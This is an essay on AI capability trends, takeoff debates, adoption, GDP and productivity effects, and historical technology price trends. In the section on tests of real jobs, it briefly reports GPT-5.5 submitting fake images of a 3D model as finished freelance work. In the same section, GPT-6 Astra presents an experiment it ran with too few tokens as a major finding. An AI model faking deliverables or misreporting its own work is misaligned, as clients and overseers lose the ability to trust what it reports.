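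Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's projections, in which compute growth slows after about 2028. In their forecast, AI reaches a one-month time horizon at 50% success in 2033, compared with 2029 if the old trend continues. At 80% success, the delay is seven years. Delays are longer for harder milestones because more of the progress towards them comes after the slowdown begins.

Those dates already look too late. In September 2026, METR put GPT-6 Astra's horizon at about a working week. A working month is about two doublings longer, so at 3.6 months per doubling AI would reach that in spring 2027, before the projected slowdown begins. METR also concluded that faster growth in training compute did not cause Anthropic's acceleration, which is hard to explain if compute is the only limit. The basic point may still hold for later progress, because if labour can't replace experiments, a slowdown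 in compute will eventually slow software as well.

### Christiano and Yudkowsky

Progress can become extremely fast without any sudden jump. In the first case in the table of doublings, the pace increases tenfold within a year and a half, but each improvement follows smoothly from the last. Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two AI safety researchers, have long disagreed about whether very powerful AI will arrive without such a jump, and they debated the question at length in 2021.

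Christiano expects people to be widely using slightly weaker systems before anyone builds an AI that could transform the world. As a test, he predicted in *Takeoff Speeds* (2018) that world output will double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. A doubling in four years means growth of 19% a year, compared with about 3% now. People often call this view "slow takeoff", but Christiano expects AI to have large effects earlier than Yudkowsky does.

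Yudkowsky thinks decisive abilities could arrive suddenly, before AI has changed much of the economy. According to Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022), he accepts that progress may look gradual in hindsight, but only once people know which measure to plot.

The disagreement affects how people should prepare. If one team gets far ahead in a sudden jump, the outcome depends mostly on whether that team has solved the technical problems beforehand. If change is more gradual, many companies and governments will be involved, and Alexander argues that building the capacity to influence their policies becomes more important.

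Developments since 2021 partly support both Christiano and Yudkowsky. AI attracted enormous investment and became useful to millions of people well before it could run a research programme, as Christiano expected. The main capability measures have also mostly risen without huge leaps between models, although Mythos Preview may have been an exception. But AI research has sped up while AI's measured effect on total economic output remains small, which fits Yudkowsky's expectation better.

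*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes how this gap could widen. The feedback loop needs only narrow abilities, such as optimising code, where a computer can quickly check the result. Most work in the economy requires broader abilities, which may improve more slowly because they depend on other data. Software efficiency could then accelerate sharply while economic growth hardly changed. If narrow abilities eventually led to broader ones, for instance through much better learning methods, the economic effects could arrive late and suddenly. Christiano's test would then fail even if AI capabilities had risen smoothly.

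## Adoption, productivity and economic growth

If AI is going to change the whole economy, we would expect more people to use it, to use it for more of their work, and to pay more for it. The number of users and the amount of use can grow at very different rates, because a person who asks a chatbot for a recipe once a week and a person who gives it half a day's work every day each count as one user.

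### Users, firms and revenue

The largest user counts come from AI companies. OpenAI announced in October 2025 that 800 million people used ChatGPT each week. That figure includes anyone who used it at least once in the week, so surveys that ask about frequency are more informative. Stewart (2026) reported in an October issue of *The Epoch Brief*, Epoch AI's newsletter, that near-daily use of AI had more than doubled.

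Epoch AI counted how many scientific preprints (papers posted before peer review) acknowledge help from AI. In mathematics, the share rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August, and 6% credited AI with a substantial research contribution. Researchers may also have become more willing to say they use AI, so actual use probably grew less than sixfold in those four months. In biology, 17% acknowledged a language model, almost as many as acknowledged specialised tools such as AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures.

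Estimates of how many businesses use AI depend heavily on the wording of the question. The US Census Bureau regularly asks a large sample of firms whether they use AI. Until late 2025 it asked only about use in producing goods and services, but it then began asking about use in any business function. The share of firms answering yes rose from roughly 10% to roughly 17%, mostly because of the new wording. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve staff paper largely completed in June, found that adoption was growing rapidly but that most firms used AI lightly or not at all.

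AI companies usually report revenue as a run rate, which is the latest month's sales multiplied by twelve. Anthropic put its run rate at about $1 billion at the start of 2025 and $14 billion in February 2026. A fast-growing company's run rate can be far above its revenue over the past twelve months. If sales grow tenfold a year, that revenue is only (1 − 1/10) / ln 10, or 39%, of the run rate. Growth is still very fast after this correction, and Carollo and colleagues find that companies producing AI models now account for a noticeable fraction of the software industry's output. Revenue is harder to inflate than a count of users, because customers have to think the product is worth the price.

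The supply of computing power has also grown quickly. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023, and by the third quarter of 2026 it was spending at a rate of nearly $40 billion a year. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6× in a year, based on chip sales and an index of how well each type of chip runs AI models. This is the capacity available if the chips' owners used them for agents, and the number of agents depends on which models they run. Stewart mentions an upper estimate of nearly 2 billion agents in the near future, if all of them use cheap models. The June issue of *The Epoch Brief* reported that demand for AI output appears to be growing much faster than supply, so a shortage of chips may explain some of the gap between what AI can do and how much people use it.

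### Tests on real jobs

Adoption figures don't show whether AI can do a job or only help with it. To find out, researchers have given AI systems work that people did for pay and judged the results as a client or employer would.

The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI created the Remote Labor Index to test AI agents on 240 freelance projects in 23 fields, including architecture, animation and data analysis. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* puts the projects' total value at over $140,000 and the professionals' total working time at over 6,000 hours. The projects came from 358 freelancers on the online marketplace Upwork, and the median project took 11.5 hours, according to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese report on the index. An agent gets the client's brief and files and must produce the finished work, which human reviewers compare with the professional's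 version. The automation rate is the share of projects on which reviewers judge the AI's work to be at least as good.

The highest automation rate rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 16.1% in July 2026 (Import AI, 2026). Claude Fable 5 set the new record, followed by Claude Opus 4.8 at 8.3% and GPT-5.5 at 6.3%. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that all three beat every model tested earlier.

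Better models were only part of the reason for the increase. The Decoder describes a new set-up in which a second agent criticises the work like a demanding client and the first agent revises it. Fable 5 also had a budget of up to $150 per project, compared with $50 for the other models, because its tokens cost more. The US export-control order of June interrupted Fable 5's evaluation after 218 projects, but its rate would have been 14.6% even if it had failed all the remaining projects.

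An AI worker with a 16% success rate can be expensive. The average project in the index was worth about $600. If Fable 5 used its full $150 budget on every project, each acceptable result would cost about $930 ($150 / 0.161). Actual costs may be well below that limit, and a client who could predict which projects suit AI would waste less. But someone also has to check the work, and AI can't yet do that reliably. The automatic graders the researchers tried overstated GPT-5.5's success rate almost threefold and that of Opus 4.8 about 2.5-fold. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted fake images of a 3D model, and a reviewer could detect the fakes only by opening the model itself.

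METR's time horizon depends on tasks being harder for AI when they take people longer, but 新智元 also reports that this relation does not hold across the index. An AI system with a time horizon of a working week in programming may well fail an animation job that takes a person an hour. Progress in programming therefore can't be used to measure progress on freelance work in general.

Epoch AI tests models on its own employees' work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes the October round, in which six models attempted 11 tasks, such as designing graphics, planning research and drafting short articles. Reviewers used the criteria they would apply to a colleague. The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. A score of 100% would mean Epoch AI could safely hand over the task. In Hong's November round, the newer Fable 5.2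 and GPT-6.2 Astra still fell short of the employee standard.

A score of 65% probably makes automation look closer than it is, because models tend to meet the easier criteria first. GPT-6 Astra, for example, ran a pilot experiment that gave the tested models too few tokens. As a result, 22% of the runs produced no answer, which GPT-6 Astra reported as a major finding about those models. Anyone using that report would need to know enough to spot the mistake.

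Hong and colleagues suggest that this helps explain why AI has had a limited effect on the economy. AI saves only part of the time a task takes if a person has to check and repair every piece of work, but it saves nearly all of that time once a model is good enough for people to stop checking. Epoch AI dropped basic chart-making from the test because Fable 5.1 usually got it right the first time, and staff now partly automate that step. If models are just short of this threshold on many tasks, small further gains in capability could have large economic effects.

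### The effect on GDP so far

Most of AI's measurable effect on US output has come from building data centres rather than from using them. *The AI Boom’s Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) puts spending on data centres and the equipment inside them at about $840 billion a year, or 2.5% of GDP. The economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh projects that this spending will total $10.3 trillion from 2025 to 2032, according to Brookings' *The $10 trillion question* (2026).

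Furman used the Federal Reserve's model of the economy to compare the actual economy with one in which this spending had stayed on its 2015–2022 trend. By the third quarter of 2026, spending was above that trend by 1.3% of GDP. Furman assumed that 75% of the extra spending went on imports, which don't add to GDP because GDP counts only what a country produces. The remaining 25% is about 0.3% of GDP. The model's estimate of the total effect on GDP is also about 0.3%, so the indirect effects, such as extra household spending and higher interest rates, seem to roughly cancel out.

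| Furman's simulation | GDP | Unemployment rate |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres, third quarter of 2026 | +0.3% | −0.1 points |
| Data centres and the stock market boom, third quarter of 2026 | +0.6% | −0.3 points |
| Data centres, end of 2028, if extra spending levels off at 1.6% of GDP | +0.45% | −0.25 points |
| Data centres, end of 2028, if it keeps rising by 0.5% of GDP a year | +0.7% | −0.35 points |

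The stock market affects growth because people who own shares spend more when share prices rise. Furman warns that this effect could reverse. If the building boom and the share-price gains both ended, the model predicts that growth would be about half a percentage point lower the following year, well short of a recession.

Other estimates are much higher. Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, attributes about 1.3 percentage points of recent growth to AI investment, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Economist Says AI Investment Added 1.3 Percentage Points to U.S. Growth* (2026). The gap between his estimate and Furman's is even wider than it looks, because Furman's 0.3% is the total effect on the level of GDP since mid-2024, which works out at less than 0.15 points of growth a year.

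The gap probably comes from imports and from economists' different assumptions about what would have happened without the AI boom. Furman calculated that information-processing equipment and software accounted for 92% of US growth in the first half of 2025 (Fortune, 2025). But he added that without the boom, interest rates and electricity prices would probably have been lower, and other sectors would have grown more. Later data fit this view. Private investment outside computers, communications equipment and data centres fell from 16.8% of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1%, and construction of factories, offices and warehouses also fell. Adding up AI investment therefore overstates its effect on growth.

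### Productivity and employment

Furman's simulation leaves out any gain from using AI. He believes such gains are beginning, but calls the signs "debatable and not large". Carollo and colleagues also find small effects and think the recent rise in US productivity growth probably has causes that predate the spread of generative AI.

A simple calculation shows why the effect could be small even with many users:

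productivity gain ≈ share of working hours that use AI × gain in those hours.

Bick, Blandin and Deming found in *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (2024) that about 40% of US adults used generative AI in August 2024, but that people used it in only 0.5–3.5% of all working hours. If AI makes those hours 25% more productive, productivity across the economy rises by 0.1–0.9%. Productivity normally varies by about that much from year to year, so economists would struggle to detect the gain. A 10% gain would require people to use AI in 40% of all working hours, assuming the same 25% improvement.

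Studies of employment disagree partly because they look at different workers. Humlum and Vestergaard's *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025) linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers to official records and found no significant effect on earnings or hours, ruling out an average effect larger than 1%. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, used US payroll data and found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to other jobs, while employment of older workers in the same occupations had not fallen. Both results could be true, since young workers in exposed jobs are a small part of the labour force. A year later, Carollo and colleagues still described the effects as small and somewhat mixed.

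Freelance markets should react to AI earlier than regular employment, because clients can stop hiring without laying anyone off. Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang followed 49,610 Upwork freelancers and more than two million contracts from January 2021 to March 2026, according to SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026). After ChatGPT appeared, demand in the categories most exposed to AI fell by about 7%. Profiles, education, job history and client ratings together became 7.8% less useful for predicting who got hired, while the hourly rate became more useful. Clients seem to have cared less about a freelancer's skill once AI could supply an average level of it.

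*Work at the Frontier*, a study by OpenAI and Upwork of the work that AI creates, found shifting demand, new combinations of skills, and larger budgets and more hours for AI-related projects. Both companies benefit from that conclusion, though it doesn't conflict with Siddiq and Zhang's. A fall of 7% over more than three years is modest compared with the recent jump in the Remote Labor Index. But the Upwork data end in March 2026, before Fable 5 came out, so they can't show how clients responded to it.

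### When most tasks become fast

Very capable AI could have a limited effect on output even if everyone used it. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2017) models an economy that needs many different tasks, where doing more of one cannot easily make up for doing less of another. As machines make some tasks cheap, money and workers move to the tasks that remain slow. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease, after William Baumol, who pointed out that a string quartet takes as many musicians and minutes to perform as it ever did.

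Suppose that a product takes ten hours of work, nine on tasks that AI can speed up and one on tasks that it can't. If AI makes the nine hours x times as fast, and workers move to wherever they are needed, output per worker becomes

1 / (0.1 + 0.9 / x)

times what it was.

| Speed-up on 90% of tasks | Output per worker | Share of time on the other 10% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1× | 10% |
| 2× | 1.8× | 18% |
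| 10× | 5.3× | 53% |
| 100× | 9.2× | 92% |
| Unlimited | 10× | 100% |

Speeding up the nine hours of work tenfold raises output more than fivefold, but a second tenfold speed-up raises it by only another 74%. Further speed-ups of those nine hours add almost nothing to output, and growth then depends on the one hour that AI can't speed up.

The example assumes that every product needs the tasks in fixed proportions. In the model of Aghion and colleagues, the limit with instant automated tasks is

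maximum output = s^(−1/(1 − σ)) times the original,

where s is the share of tasks that resist automation and σ is the elasticity of substitution, here between tasks. With s at 10%, the maximum is 10× if σ is 0 and 100× if σ is 0.5. If σ is 1 or more, there is no maximum. Nobody knows the right σ for an economy in which machines do most of the work, because no such economy has existed.

The limit also rises as people find ways to automate the remaining tasks. In the fixed-proportions example, it doubles when s falls from 10% to 5%. Aghion and colleagues show that growth can stay steady if a constant fraction of the remaining tasks is automated each year. They think this could explain why two centuries of automation have not led to explosive growth.

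Growth can still be fast despite a bottleneck. A tenfold rise in output over ten years is growth of 26% a year, and over fifty years it is 4.7% a year. Both are much faster than the roughly 2% a year by which US output per person has usually grown. The 10% that is hard to automate limits how far output can rise before growth slows again, but the speed of the rise depends on how quickly the other 90% is automated and how quickly workers can switch jobs.

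Daron Acemoglu reached a far lower estimate in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) by assuming that AI would affect few tasks. He estimated that within ten years companies could profitably use it for tasks worth 4.6% of GDP, cutting the cost of those tasks by about 14.4%. Multiplying the two gives a productivity gain of about 0.7% over the decade. The method is reasonable, but the 4.6% figure was based on early studies of what AI could do, and it looks much too low now that AI systems can complete some freelance projects on their own.

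### Could growth become explosive?

*Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) examines what happens if AI can replace human labour across nearly the whole economy. It defines explosive growth as about 30% a year, roughly ten times the usual rate for the world economy. Output growing at 30% a year doubles every 2.6 years.

A standard equation for output is

Y = A × K^α × L^(1 − α),

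where K is capital (machines and buildings), L is labour and A is the level of technology. If α is 0.4 and investors double the capital, output rises by only 32%, because the number of workers is the same. But if AI systems can do the work, investors can double L as well, by building more computers. Output then doubles, which pays for the next round of investment. Some of the added AI workers can also do research, which raises A, so output more than doubles and the next doubling takes less time.

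How fast the AI workforce can grow depends on how quickly an AI worker pays for itself. Suppose the hardware for one AI worker costs $50,000, and the worker earns $50,000 a year after running costs. If the owners spend half the earnings on hardware for more AI workers, the AI workforce grows 50% a year. Human populations have never grown nearly that fast. As AI workers became plentiful, their earnings would fall unless factories, energy and everything else they work with grew as well.

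Erdil and Besiroglu considered nine objections to the idea that AI could cause explosive economic growth, including regulation, production bottlenecks and the difficulty of making AI do what people want. They thought most were unlikely to be decisive. They concluded that explosive growth is plausible if AI can broadly replace human labour, but that high confidence is not yet justified.

Much of the disagreement with the bottleneck argument is about whether the last 10% will remain. Aghion and colleagues themselves show that growth can keep accelerating if machines take over every task. AI still fails on 84% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index, but most of those failures look like shortcomings that better models could fix. People may keep doing other work for different reasons. Laws may require a human judge, and patients may want a human nurse however good the alternative is. Physical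 work needs robots, which take longer to build and improve than software. Sustained growth of 30% a year would require such work to be a fairly small share of the economy or easy to do without.

One public bet is on whether US output per person will rise at least 15% in a single year, measured from its previous peak, by the end of 2033. The economist Arnold Kling reads its terms as odds of four to one against, according to EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026). Those odds imply a probability of about 20%, which is high for growth so far outside normal experience.

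### The case for slow diffusion

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will take decades to transform the economy, however fast the models improve. They distinguish between inventing new methods, developing useful products, adopting those products and reorganising work around them, and argue that each stage can only happen so fast. People and institutions change slowly, as they did with electricity, and they have good reason to be slow where mistakes are dangerous.

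One of Narayanan and Kapoor's examples is a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, developed by the health software company Epic. The tool did well in the company's own tests, but in real hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and gave doctors many false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it sometimes predicted what the doctor already knew. Developers often discover such problems only by using a system in practice, and they would have needed to do so even with a more powerful algorithm. Narayanan and Kapoor also cite the small share of working hours spent using AI in the 2024 survey as evidence that its apparently rapid adoption was shallow.

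Scott Alexander and the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, replied in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025). They pointed out that doctors, lawyers and programmers had started using chatbots without waiting for their institutions. A sufficiently capable AI might also fit into a company as a new employee does, by reading its documents and asking questions, so the company wouldn't need to reorganise first. And AI companies can use their own models immediately, so slow adoption elsewhere would do little to limit the feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research.

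The comparison with a new employee seems right for some kinds of work, but it leaves out liability and trust. A hospital can hold a doctor responsible for a mistake, and it knows roughly what kinds of mistakes doctors make. New firms built around AI could still force change by taking customers from slower ones. That would take years in industries that need licences, buildings or long relationships with clients.

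As of late 2026, the evidence supports part of each position. Narayanan and Kapoor have been right so far about the economy as a whole, where productivity gains are hard to find and most firms make little or no use of AI. But adoption has been very fast where individuals can decide for themselves whether to use AI and can easily check the results. Examples include mathematicians and the programmers who refused to join METR's trial because they would have had to work without AI.

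The weak productivity figures are also poorer evidence for slow diffusion than they seem. A company that doesn't hand over its work to AI may be slow to change, or it may have tried the best models and found that they weren't good enough. Hong's results suggest that the second reason explains much of the low adoption. If so, adoption could speed up sharply once models are good enough. Epoch AI started to automate its charts within about four months of the release of Fable 5, the model before the one that proved good enough. But a small research organisation that studies AI is among the quickest adopters. A hospital or a bank would have to test the same system, insure it and agree on who is responsible for its errors.

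## Rates of change in other technologies

In the argument about AI and the economy, people who expect slow adoption cite the history of electricity, while people who expect rapid progress cite the history of computer chips. Researchers have collected price records for dozens of technologies, which show how far ahead price trends usually hold.

### Moore's law

In 1965, electronic components were cheapest to make when about 50 were put on one chip. Using fewer spread the cost of the chip and its package over fewer components, while using more made too many chips faulty. Moore (1965), in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, observed that the number of components that minimized the cost of each had roughly doubled every year. He expected it to keep doubling for at least ten years and reach 65,000 by 1975. He extrapolated from only five data points, according to the Computer History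 Museum's *1965*.

The number of components on a chip doubled nine times in those ten years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Better, Cheaper Chips*. That is about 500-fold growth, half of what Moore had forecast. In *Progress in Digital Integrated Electronics* (1975), Moore attributed the growth partly to larger chips and finer lines. Lines had narrowed from about 25 micrometres in 1961 to 5, which alone fits 25 times as many components into the same area. He then lowered his forecast to a doubling every two years.

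That slower rate has held for half a century. Intel's first microprocessor had 2,300 transistors in 1971, and Nvidia's B200, an AI chip made of two joined dies, had 208 billion in 2024. The count doubled every 2.0 years on average. But extra transistors no longer increase the speed of a single processor core as much as they once did. The computer scientists John Hennessy and David Patterson found that this speed rose about 52% a year from 1986 to 2003, and only about 3.5% a year after 2015. AI chips partly avoid this problem by doing many calculations in parallel.

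Sustaining the trend also took ever more research effort, and the industry treated it as a target. The Computer History Museum calls it a self-fulfilling prophecy. AI trends may be self-fulfilling in a similar way, because companies decide how much to invest partly by extrapolating them.

### Progress with time or with production

Analysts now apply Moore's law to any technology whose cost falls exponentially:

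cost = c₀ × e^(−mt),

where c₀ is the starting cost, t is time in years and m is the rate of improvement. The main alternative is older. In 1936 the aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright found that the cost of an aircraft fell as a power of the number built:

cost = B × x^(−w),

where x is cumulative production and B and w are constants. Each doubling of x cuts the cost by a fraction 1 − 2^(−w), called the learning rate. Wright studied only how factories got better at making a fixed design, as *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) points out. Later researchers extended his law to whole industries, where new designs account for some of the gains.

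Solar panels are the best-known example. ITRPV (2026), an industry roadmap, finds that between 1976 and 2025 their price fell 26% with each doubling of cumulative shipments, which makes w about 0.43.

The difference between the two laws matters for policy, because a government can speed up progress by buying more under Wright's law, whereas under Moore's law costs fall with time regardless of how much is produced. The laws are usually hard to tell apart in past data because production tends to grow exponentially. If x grows as e^(gt), Wright's law becomes Moore's law with m = w × g. With w at 0.43 and production growing 30% a year (g = 0.26), costs fall about 11% a year under either law.

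Solar panel prices may soon show whether Wright's law or Moore's law predicts better. Manufacturers shipped 706 gigawatts of panels in 2025, almost the same as in 2024, and 3,178 gigawatts in total since the industry began. If shipments stay flat, the next doubling of that total will take 4.5 years. Wright's law then predicts that prices will fall about 6.5% a year, and half as fast during the doubling after that, while Moore's law predicts no slowdown. The same ambiguity exists for AI. Spending has grown exponentially along with capability, so the record so far can't show how much progress would continue if spending levelled off.

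### How well trends predict

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested six such laws on 62 technologies, with 10 to 39 years of data for each. For each past date, they fitted every law to the earlier data alone and compared its forecasts with what happened next. Wright's law predicted best, with Moore's close behind. A law that combined the two fitted past data well but forecast so badly that they dropped it. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) also found only a slight advantage for Wright's law, and the two laws usually erred in the same direction.

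In the 2013 study, forecast errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between laws. Errors also grew quickly with the length of the forecast. The study's forecast for solar electricity, made with data up to 2009, had an expected error of a factor of two for 2020 and a factor of five for 2030.

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how fast errors should grow. They treated the logarithm of cost as a random walk with a trend. Every year it changes by an average amount μ plus a random shock, with standard deviation K, and the shocks accumulate. For a forecast τ years ahead, based on m past yearly changes,

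variance of the error = K² × (τ + τ² / m).

The τ term comes from future shocks. The τ² / m term comes from misjudging the trend itself, and it becomes the larger of the two when the forecast period is longer than the historical record. Farmer and Lafond checked the formula against 6,391 forecasts for 53 technologies. Errors grew with time as predicted but were larger than the formula implied, because good and bad years tend to come in runs, so they added a correction for this.

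Their own forecast for solar panels is now old enough to check. The price was $0.82 per watt in 2013, with μ = −0.10, K = 0.15 and m = 33. For 2025, twelve years ahead, the central forecast is

0.82 × e^(−0.10 × 12) ≈ $0.25.

The correction multiplies the variance by about 1.82, giving 0.15² × (12 + 144/33) × 1.82 ≈ 0.67 and a standard deviation of 0.82. A 95% band extends two standard deviations each way, a factor of e^1.64, or about 5, so it runs from $0.05 to $1.27.

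ITRPV puts the solar panel price at the end of 2025 at $0.09 per watt, or about $0.065 in 2013 dollars. The central forecast was almost four times that. The price was still inside the forecast band, though the band was so wide that it also included prices well above the 2013 level. The model assigned about a 5% probability to a price this low or lower. Part of the miss was due to a glut of panels, which probably pushed prices down further than costs.

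AI forecasts should have even wider bands, partly because technologies that improve faster are less predictable. Across the 53 technologies, K was roughly 0.02 + 0.76 × the yearly rate of improvement. A technology that improves 3× a year has a rate of ln 3, or 1.1, so K would be about 0.86, and a typical year would miss the trend by a factor of more than two. This estimate is an extrapolation, since no technology in the data improved that fast. Short records also make AI forecasts less certain. A five-year forecast based on three yearly changes has 2.3 times the variance of one based on 33.

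The study left out 13 of its original 66 technologies because they showed no statistically significant improvement. One was nuclear power, whose cost had risen. The results are therefore good evidence that a technology with a clear record of improvement will keep improving, but not that every promising technology will.

### Current rates compared

The table expresses each record as a yearly growth factor. Most rows show how much more a dollar buys each year.

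| Quantity | Period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI at a given benchmark score, per dollar | 2024–2025 | 5–10× | 4–5 months |
| DNA sequencing per dollar | 2001–2026 | 1.8× | 15 months |
| Transistors per dollar | 38 years of data | 1.65× | 17 months |
| AI chip performance per dollar | 2023–2025 | 1.49× | 1.7 years |
| Solar panel capacity per dollar | 1980–2013 | 1.11× | 7 years |
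| Solar panel capacity per dollar | 2013–2025 | 1.24× | 3.3 years |
| Battery capacity per dollar | 2010–2026 | 1.17× | 4.4 years |
| Computing power of AI chips sold | Since 2024 | 2.5× | 9 months |
| Industrial robots installed | 2014–2024 | 1.09× | 8 years |

AI hardware is therefore not exceptional. The 49% annual rate that Epoch AI measures for AI chips is below the long-run rate for transistors in Farmer and Lafond. The price of a fixed level of AI performance has fallen unusually fast, but it also reflects better software and thinner profit margins, and the record covers only a year and a half. Other technologies have also had short bursts of rapid change. The US National Human Genome Research Institute put the cost of sequencing a human genome at about $95 million in 2001, $7 million in late 2007 and $8,000 four years later. The cost fell more than fivefold annually during those last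 four years, as new kinds of machine replaced the old, but only roughly halved between 2015 and 2022. The latest figure, a $60 genome that Ultima Genomics (2026) announced in October, is a manufacturer's claim and probably covers fewer costs than the institute's figures.

Factories must install industrial robots one by one. The International Federation of Robotics counted 542,000 new industrial robots in 2024, about two and a half times as many as ten years earlier, while the supply of computing power for AI grows by about that factor every year.

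Battery prices show that a long trend can temporarily reverse. McKerracher, of the research firm BloombergNEF, gives an average pack price of $1,474 per kilowatt-hour in 2010 and $108 in 2025. The firm then forecast $105 for 2026, according to EVXL's *Global EV Battery Prices to Drop 3% in 2026, BloombergNEF Forecasts* (2025). Instead, the price rose 5% after inflation, to $117, according to EconoTimes' *Lithium-Ion Battery Pack Costs Rise 5% to $117 per Kilowatt-Hour in 2026* (2026). Prices for grid-storage packs rose 23% because demand was unexpectedly strong and some cells ran short, according to 陆's *全球储能电池组价格上涨23%，明年还有多少降本空间？* (2026). BloombergNEF expects prices to fall again in 2027. Demand for AI output has also been growing faster than the supply of chips, so AI prices could also rise temporarily without any slowdown in the technology.

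### Kurzweil's accelerating returns

The inventor Ray Kurzweil went further than Moore in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), arguing that the rate of exponential growth itself increases because each generation of technology helps people build the next. His main evidence was the price of computing over the twentieth century, which fell across five successive technologies: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Each followed an S-curve, and the next took over as it levelled off. Kurzweil concluded that progress in the twenty-first century would equal roughly 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000.

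The computing data partly support him. Farmer and Lafond cite two long-run studies in which computers improved faster than exponentially, and they suggest that Moore's law is a reasonable approximation only over periods of about 50 years or less.

Kurzweil's broader claim, that all of evolution and history follows the same pattern, is much weaker. It relies on lists of milestones, from the origin of life to the computer, that get closer together towards the present. People remember recent events in more detail, which produces this pattern by itself. Suppose a historian picks events from 100,000, 10,000, 1,000, 100 and 10 years ago. Each gap is a tenth of the one before, so history seems to speed up towards the present. A historian choosing events the same way in 1500 would have seen it speed up towards 1500. Kurzweil replied that 15 lists by different authors gave similar results, but all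 those authors were looking back from about the same date.

A chain of S-curves is easy to draw in hindsight, but the curve for one technology, such as vacuum tubes, doesn't show when a successor will arrive, or whether one will. Airliners got faster for decades, up through the arrival of jets, but today's fly no faster than those of the 1960s. In AI, reasoning models arrived as gains from larger pretraining runs seemed to be fading, but that doesn't guarantee that another advance will follow when gains from reasoning models fade.

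Accelerating curves can also end abruptly. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports that the size of the British navy's largest battleships followed a curve that would have become infinite in the late 1860s. The *Great Eastern*, a passenger ship about five times as heavy as any before it, came out in 1858. It lost money for years, and apparently no one built a larger one for some forty years.

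### Sudden jumps

Grace's article summarises *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, substantially updated in 2020), in which the research group AI Impacts searched for sudden jumps in progress. The investigation measures a jump by how many years ahead of the earlier trend it went. If a quantity had been growing by 2 units a year and then rose by 200 units in five years, it made 100 years of progress in five, a jump of 95 years.

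The group examined 38 trends and found 88 jumps of at least ten years' progress. Many came from trends too irregular to give a reliable baseline. Only ten events clearly caused a jump of more than 100 years: the Pyramid of Djoser, the *Great Eastern*, the first two transatlantic telegraph cables, the first non-stop transatlantic flight, the George Washington Bridge, the Paris Gun of the First World War, nuclear weapons, the intercontinental missile and a ceramic superconductor. Twelve of the 38 trends (32%) had at least one such jump. The share among all trends is probably lower, because the researchers looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps.

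Sudden jumps in technology have had different causes. Nuclear weapons used a new physical process and were thousands of times as powerful, weight for weight, as earlier explosives. Other jumps came from steady progress that crossed a threshold. Aircraft had been getting faster for years, and by the time one had the range to cross the Atlantic, they were far faster than ships, so the record for the crossing jumped. Still other jumps happened because builders wanted something enormous. The Paris Gun fired shells 25 miles high, against an earlier record of about one mile, but it was too inaccurate to hit anything smaller than a city.

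Jumps were much more common in single features, such as the size of a ship, than in measures of overall performance or value. Nuclear weapons, for instance, were not clearly a cheaper way to get an explosion. The study found no jump of ten years or more in either of its AI trends, which were chess programs between 1984 and 2018 and image recognition when AlexNet appeared in 2012. The recent jump with Claude Mythos Preview, which made over eight months of progress in two, is small by this standard. But AI is already advancing so fast that a ten-year jump would mean about 140 points on the capability index at its current rate.

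The threshold cases may be the most relevant to AI, which could suddenly become far more useful once people can stop checking its work. Jumps also often came with a lasting change in the rate of progress. In 14 of the 15 trends whose growth rate changed sharply, at least one such change coincided with a jump. After the ceramic superconductor of 1987, the record temperature for superconductivity rose 5.7 degrees a year, up from 0.41. Grace calls this pattern a quick observation that needs checking, but it suggests that a jump in AI would be a reason to expect faster progress afterwards.

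### From invention to productivity

Rapid technical progress has often taken decades to raise productivity. The economic historian Paul David described the best-known case in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Thomas Edison opened his first power stations in the early 1880s, but in 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. Their share passed half only around 1919, and manufacturing productivity surged over the next decade.

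David's explanation focuses on factory layout. A steam engine turned a long shaft, and belts carried power from it to every machine. Many owners first replaced the engine with one large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts, which saved some fuel but changed little else. The large gains came when each machine got its own motor. Owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work, use lighter single-storey buildings, and stop one machine without stopping the rest. These changes usually required a new factory, and few owners would abandon an old one that still made money. David estimated that the spread of these smaller motors accounted for about half of the productivity acceleration of the 1920s.

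| Technology | Starting point | Clear effect on productivity | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam, Britain | Watt's patent, 1769 | After 1830, strongest in 1850–1870 | 60–80 years |
| Electricity, US | First power stations, 1882 | 1920s | About 40 years |
| Computers, US | First microprocessor, 1971 | 1995–2004 | About 25 years |

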